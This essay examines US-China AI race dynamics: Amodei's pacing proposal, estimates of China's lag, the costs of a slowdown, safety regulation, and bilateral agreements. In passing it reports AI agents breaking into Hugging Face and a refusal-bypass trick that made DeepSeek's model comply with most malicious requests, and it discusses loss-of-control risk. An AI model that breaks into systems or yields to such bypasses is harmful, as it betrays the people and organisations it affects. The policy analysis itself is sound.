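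Amodei answers that his law would cover only frontier companies, so most startups would be exempt. Altman likewise says that standards should let new companies and developers of open models compete, according to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*. Neither answer fully meets the objection, because a startup would have to comply as soon as it built a frontier model, which is when it would begin to threaten the leaders. But a single training run can already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an audit would probably add little to the barrier to entry.

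A speed limit could also protect the leaders because, if every company slows down by the same amount, the one in front stays in front. A joke reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) retitled Amodei's essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". But his waiting period would also be a major disadvantage to Anthropic, because the company with the best new model has the most to gain from using it in research straight away.

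Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the capture theory less well. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Amodei also says that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points, though a large company can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small one.

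A company might ask for binding rules to exclude newcomers, or only to get relief from the race, as the companies do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Because the request fits either motive, an accusation of self-interest doesn't settle whether a rule is a good idea. It is more useful to look at whom the rule would burden and who would enforce it.

Hot Air, a partisan opinion site, objects that the outside auditors would come from Anthropic's own circle, arguing that much of the AI safety field shares funders and personal ties with the company. The worry is reasonable even without the site's more personal accusations, because few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. Amodei's plan would let government agencies do the testing or license others to do it, which would address the worry better if the agencies also assigned the testers.

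Le Pogam also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to the risk that officials with the power to stop AI development would abuse it or make mistakes. Amodei wants them to follow a defined administrative process, which would limit their discretion but not remove it. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite concern. He supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts that they would constrain developers.

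## The race between the United States and China

Proposals to slow AI development in the United States meet the objection that China wouldn't slow down too. On this view, American developers can take only as much care as their country's lead allows, like the leader in Armstrong's model. Whether that is true depends on what China's government wants and how fast Chinese developers would catch up if the Americans held back.

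### What each government wants

The US government describes AI as a contest it means to win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. When Amodei and other company heads asked for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, 2026). That month he also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*.

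The goal of the race is less clear. Much of the Action Plan concerns data centres, exports, and getting companies and government offices to use AI. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

China's official plans put more emphasis on using AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Abroad, China offers itself as a partner to countries without frontier developers, and it formed AI partnerships with 28 of them at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

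Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They cite ÓhÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race talk and now thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if belief in the story keeps regulation light.

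Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. DeepSeek has long named AGI as its goal, and a co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). A government that wanted superintelligence would have good reasons not to announce it, so the public record can't settle whether China's government wants it.

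China's aim in developing AI matters mainly because it would affect how China responds to an American slowdown. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals could accept limits on the most dangerous models without giving up much, while one that wants lasting dominance would see a slowdown as a chance to get ahead. But even the first kind of government needs capable general models, which could be dangerous regardless of their intended use.

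Each side also reacts to what the other says. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. Amodei wrote in his essay asking for pacing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering", and Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported.

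### How far behind China is

US officials tend to describe the country's lead over China as large but fragile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned against losing an "AI arms race" (both in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief*, 2026).

The usual way to measure the American lead is to find an American model and a later Chinese one with about the same test scores, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI gets an average of seven months this way. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses that figure as a starting point in an analysis of what a slowdown would do, but argues that it understates the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, whereas Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk author's own estimate adds about two months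 for this.

A second method estimates the American lead from computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

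ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on how much distillation helps, and IFP had few experiments from which to estimate that. ChinaTalk suspects that following helps even more than IFP thinks, because Chinese developers can also buy older training data cheaply, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets.

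| Source | China's lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 | Release dates of models with similar scores |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months, plus about 2 for unreleased American models | Epoch AI's figure and similar estimates |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | 13 months without distillation, 6.5 with it | Computing power |
| US and British governments, in Council on Foreign Relations | About 6 months for Kimi K3 | Assessment of cyber capabilities |
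| Asia Society | 2 to 3 months | Recent market data on frontier models |

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on who makes them, and governments and companies both have a stake in the results. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. A joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The White House also said that Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American developers.

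Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the shortest estimate of the U.S. lead, two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and argues from this trend that withholding chips doesn't preserve a lead. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's average, though an average since 2023 can hide a recent narrowing. If the United States leads by only a few months, the exact number matters a lot, because a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead but more than half of a lead of two and a half months.

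### What a slowdown would cost the United States

ChinaTalk argues that if American developers slowed down by six months, China would gain less than the six months most people assume, because some of China's speed comes from following the United States. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who can keep up with less effort because the rider in front blocks some of the wind. When the rider in front slows down, the cyclist behind loses some of that shelter.

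If a rule made American developers hold finished models for six extra months of testing, they would keep building better models in the meantime, so their real lead wouldn't shrink. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from new American models. The newest Chinese models might compare better with the models Americans could buy, but not with those inside American developers' laboratories.

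A limit on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would slow American developers. ChinaTalk expects the slowdown to be smaller than it sounds, because each equal step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. If a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Halving American computing power would then shorten the lead by about three months. Halving it twice would shorten the lead by six and a half months, nearly all of the lead that Epoch AI measures, though Chinese developers would also have less new American work to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

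The evidence that China depends on American models is too weak to support the argument. *America First*, an essay that makes a similar case, admits that its evidence consists mostly of "a few interesting tweets" and points out that Chinese researchers invented several techniques that American developers now use. ChinaTalk replies that developers with more chips can run more experiments, so they should find more of these techniques.

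American developers are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences hold, Chinese developers have already lost much of the help they got from distillation, and an American slowdown can't take that away again. But in that case the US lead should also be growing. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences are enough, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and developers can't hide the steps a model takes when it writes code on a customer's computer. In September, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, targeting software engineering and other long tasks.

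Chinese models seem to be closest to American ones in coding, which is also the skill that matters most if AI starts to automate AI research. A developer that could automate its research would speed up without needing to follow anyone. If China came near that point while an American rule barred American developers from using AI in research, an American lead of a few months could vanish quickly. ChinaTalk's argument therefore holds best for delayed releases and for limits that governments can lift at short notice.

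Lifland raises a different objection, that even if the United States keeps its lead, the lead is too short to be much use. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, and the United States is only months ahead. In his view, a domestic slowdown has to be a first step toward an agreement with China. His objection does not refute ChinaTalk's more modest conclusion that the United States could regulate its own developers without waiting for such an agreement.

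If Chinese developers do depend on copying American models, releasing those models sooner also speeds up China. Shortening a safety test by a month would therefore extend the American lead by less than a month.

### The missile gap

Governments have relied on bad estimates in earlier races. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest figures. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

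American satellites then photographed the Soviet launch sites, and the National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true number as 4, against 40 American missiles, so the United States had been ahead. It still kept building, and had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967.

Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where the companies with the best information about the race also profit from fear of losing it. Today's estimates are better grounded in one way, since anyone can test a released Chinese model, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its missiles before there were satellites. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models or easily count secret data centres. Estimates can also understate a rival's progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before American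 intelligence thought likely.

### American safety bodies and laws

The US AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of a public safety body that changed as the government shifted its focus to competition. The Biden administration created it in 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. Its head left in February 2025, when the new administration was trying to dismiss recently hired staff across the government. According to Rendall and colleagues, most federal employees who worked on AI were recent hires.

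In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to keep testing models for national security risks, and also to assess foreign models and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Rivalry with China was therefore one motive among several, and an administration hostile to regulation might have made the same change without it.

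The centre still tested Claude models before their release. Competition also led it to take on new work, such as comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. This was useful safety work, but it did not show whether American models are safe enough.

Competition with China has also become a standard argument against AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China win. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that in December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked David Sacks to prepare a single federal law. Companies had their own reasons to oppose fifty sets of rules, so they may often have cited China to lend respectability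 to positions they would have taken anyway. The argument also didn't stop California from passing a law on frontier developers.

In November 2026, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He added that China had none.

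The administration has sometimes chosen caution when a danger was specific enough. After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do to computer networks, the White House began examining frontier models before release. The process is officially voluntary, but ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a description of it as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". A government that cared only about beating China would have had little reason to slow the release of an American model. The rivalry evidently leaves some room for safety, but it has left less for general rules that would apply before anyone had found a danger.

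### What Chinese developers test and publish

China regulates AI, contrary to Trump's claim that it has no guardrails. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and assess their security before offering them to the Chinese public. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, told the *Global Times* that China now has a fairly complete system of regulation, with special rules for human-like AI and for agents. The *Global Times* is a state newspaper and unlikely to print the opposite view, but the rules exist and bind companies, whereas the White House Accord does not.

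China's AI rules mostly address dangers other than a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control. The registration rules largely cover what a chatbot may say, including on politically sensitive topics, so complying with them reveals little about whether a company has tested its models for either ability. Chinese officials have begun to discuss such risks, and a national safety framework of September 2025 mentions loss of control, but the framework doesn't bind developers as the content rules do.

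Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that reports on AI safety in China, found in 2025 that few of the leading developers had described safety tests in their research papers. But seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and DeepSeek added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have also written a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds much like those in American safety policies.

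Outside tests suggest that the safeguards are weaker too. When the US government's centre used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's best-protected model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre has a mandate to promote American AI, so an independent repetition would be useful, but the difference is too large for bias alone to explain. The difference also matters less than it seems for open-weight models like DeepSeek's, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

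Competition is a plausible cause of Chinese developers' weak safety testing. They are trying to catch up with American developers that have far more chips, which leaves them less computing power for tests, and they compete fiercely with one another. But a company may also neglect tests because neither its government nor its customers ask for them, and no evidence shows how much each cause contributes. The weak testing gives Americans who favour racing one of their better arguments, because it makes it harder to believe that the world would be safer with a Chinese developer in the lead.

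### The case for racing

The case for racing starts from the belief that somebody will build superintelligent AI whatever the United States does. If the first to build it would gain lasting power over everyone else, it matters enormously who gets there first. An authoritarian government could use such a system to watch and control its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it. Losing to such a rival might be worse than accepting some extra risk of an accident. Amodei, who wants development to slow down, still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

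Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could improve safety, because a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on making its systems safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic makes a related argument in a paper on 2028. It wants democracies to build a commanding lead, partly to avoid a close and destabilising race. In most of the mathematical models, too, close races are usually more dangerous.

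Rendall and colleagues answer that a lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to make AI safer, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also lead to dictatorship in the United States. China might attack before it let a rival gain a decisive advantage, and most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a source of conflict between the two countries. Most importantly, neither country wins if it loses control of the AI it builds.

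The winner might not gain lasting power, either. Asia Society argues that AI is a series of advances that rivals can copy, with no finish line, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. If that is right, coming second would be much less bad than the case for racing assumes. But self-improving AI could make a short lead decisive, which the atomic bomb did not do, so the nuclear comparison doesn't rule out lasting power.

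How much risk would be worth taking depends on a few quantities. Suppose that a safe world led by the United States is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A safe world led by China is worth v, which equals one minus the enmity in Armstrong's model. If the chance of catastrophe is r and the chance that the United States leads is w, the expected value is

(1 − r) × (w + (1 − w)v).

Say that slowing down leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that racing gives the United States a 90% chance of leading. The table shows how high the risk from racing could be before slowing down became the better choice. The numbers are invented:

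| Value of a Chinese lead (v) | If slowing leaves a 70% chance of leading | If slowing leaves an 85% chance of leading |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 19% | 12% |
| 0 | 30% | 15% |
| −1 | 55% | 21% |

The last row is for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than a catastrophe, and who will therefore accept more danger than the other rows allow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this view with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Even for someone with this view, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much of the lead a slowdown would lose. If ChinaTalk is right that it would lose little, the second column applies, and racing justifies between 2 and 11 points of added risk instead of between 9 and 45.

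The calculation assumes that China does not respond to what the United States does. If American racing makes China race too, the United States may end up with the same 70% chance of leading and a higher chance of catastrophe. That is worse than slowing down for any value of v up to 1, provided that the outcome of slowing down was worth having. The calculation also assumes that the danger is the same whichever country leads. If China would be more careless in the lead, as its developers' record suggests it might be, racing is worth somewhat more.

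In Tan's model, a catastrophe that would harm both states does not affect either state's decision, so both may deploy AGI early even though each expects to be worse off. Tan calls the conditions where this happens the "suicide region". Trump gave a version of this reasoning when CBS asked him about the risks: "If we don’t have it, China’s going to have it."

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because they don't change the prize for winning. Events in 2026 partly tested this prediction. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, the two governments agreed to talk, but neither slowed its developers. Tan's result holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If a state could hold back and expect its rival to do the same, it would be in the stag hunt instead.

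Concern about an authoritarian rival is a reason for the United States to stay ahead, but there are ways to do that without taking less care over safety. Anthropic asks for tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against distillation, neither of which requires an American developer to skip a safety test. Limits on chip sales do have drawbacks. Chinese companies supplied less than 10% of China's AI chips before the American controls of 2022 and nearly 50% three years later, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The limits may also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

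Lifland wants a pause but would accept racing in some cases. If the United States had paused, negotiated seriously and found China determined to reach superintelligence regardless, he would want American developers to resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to begin a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and China's State Council called it AI. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

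Even the incident channel will take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. He believes China is close enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which makes further agreement harder.

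The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Bessent said the two agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

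Before the meeting, he had said that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues recommend something similar. They think joint research on safety could succeed even if talks on limits fail, because it would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. Unlike a joint slowdown, this research does not require either side to trust the other or give up any speed. Neither government has offered to let the other check what its developers are training.
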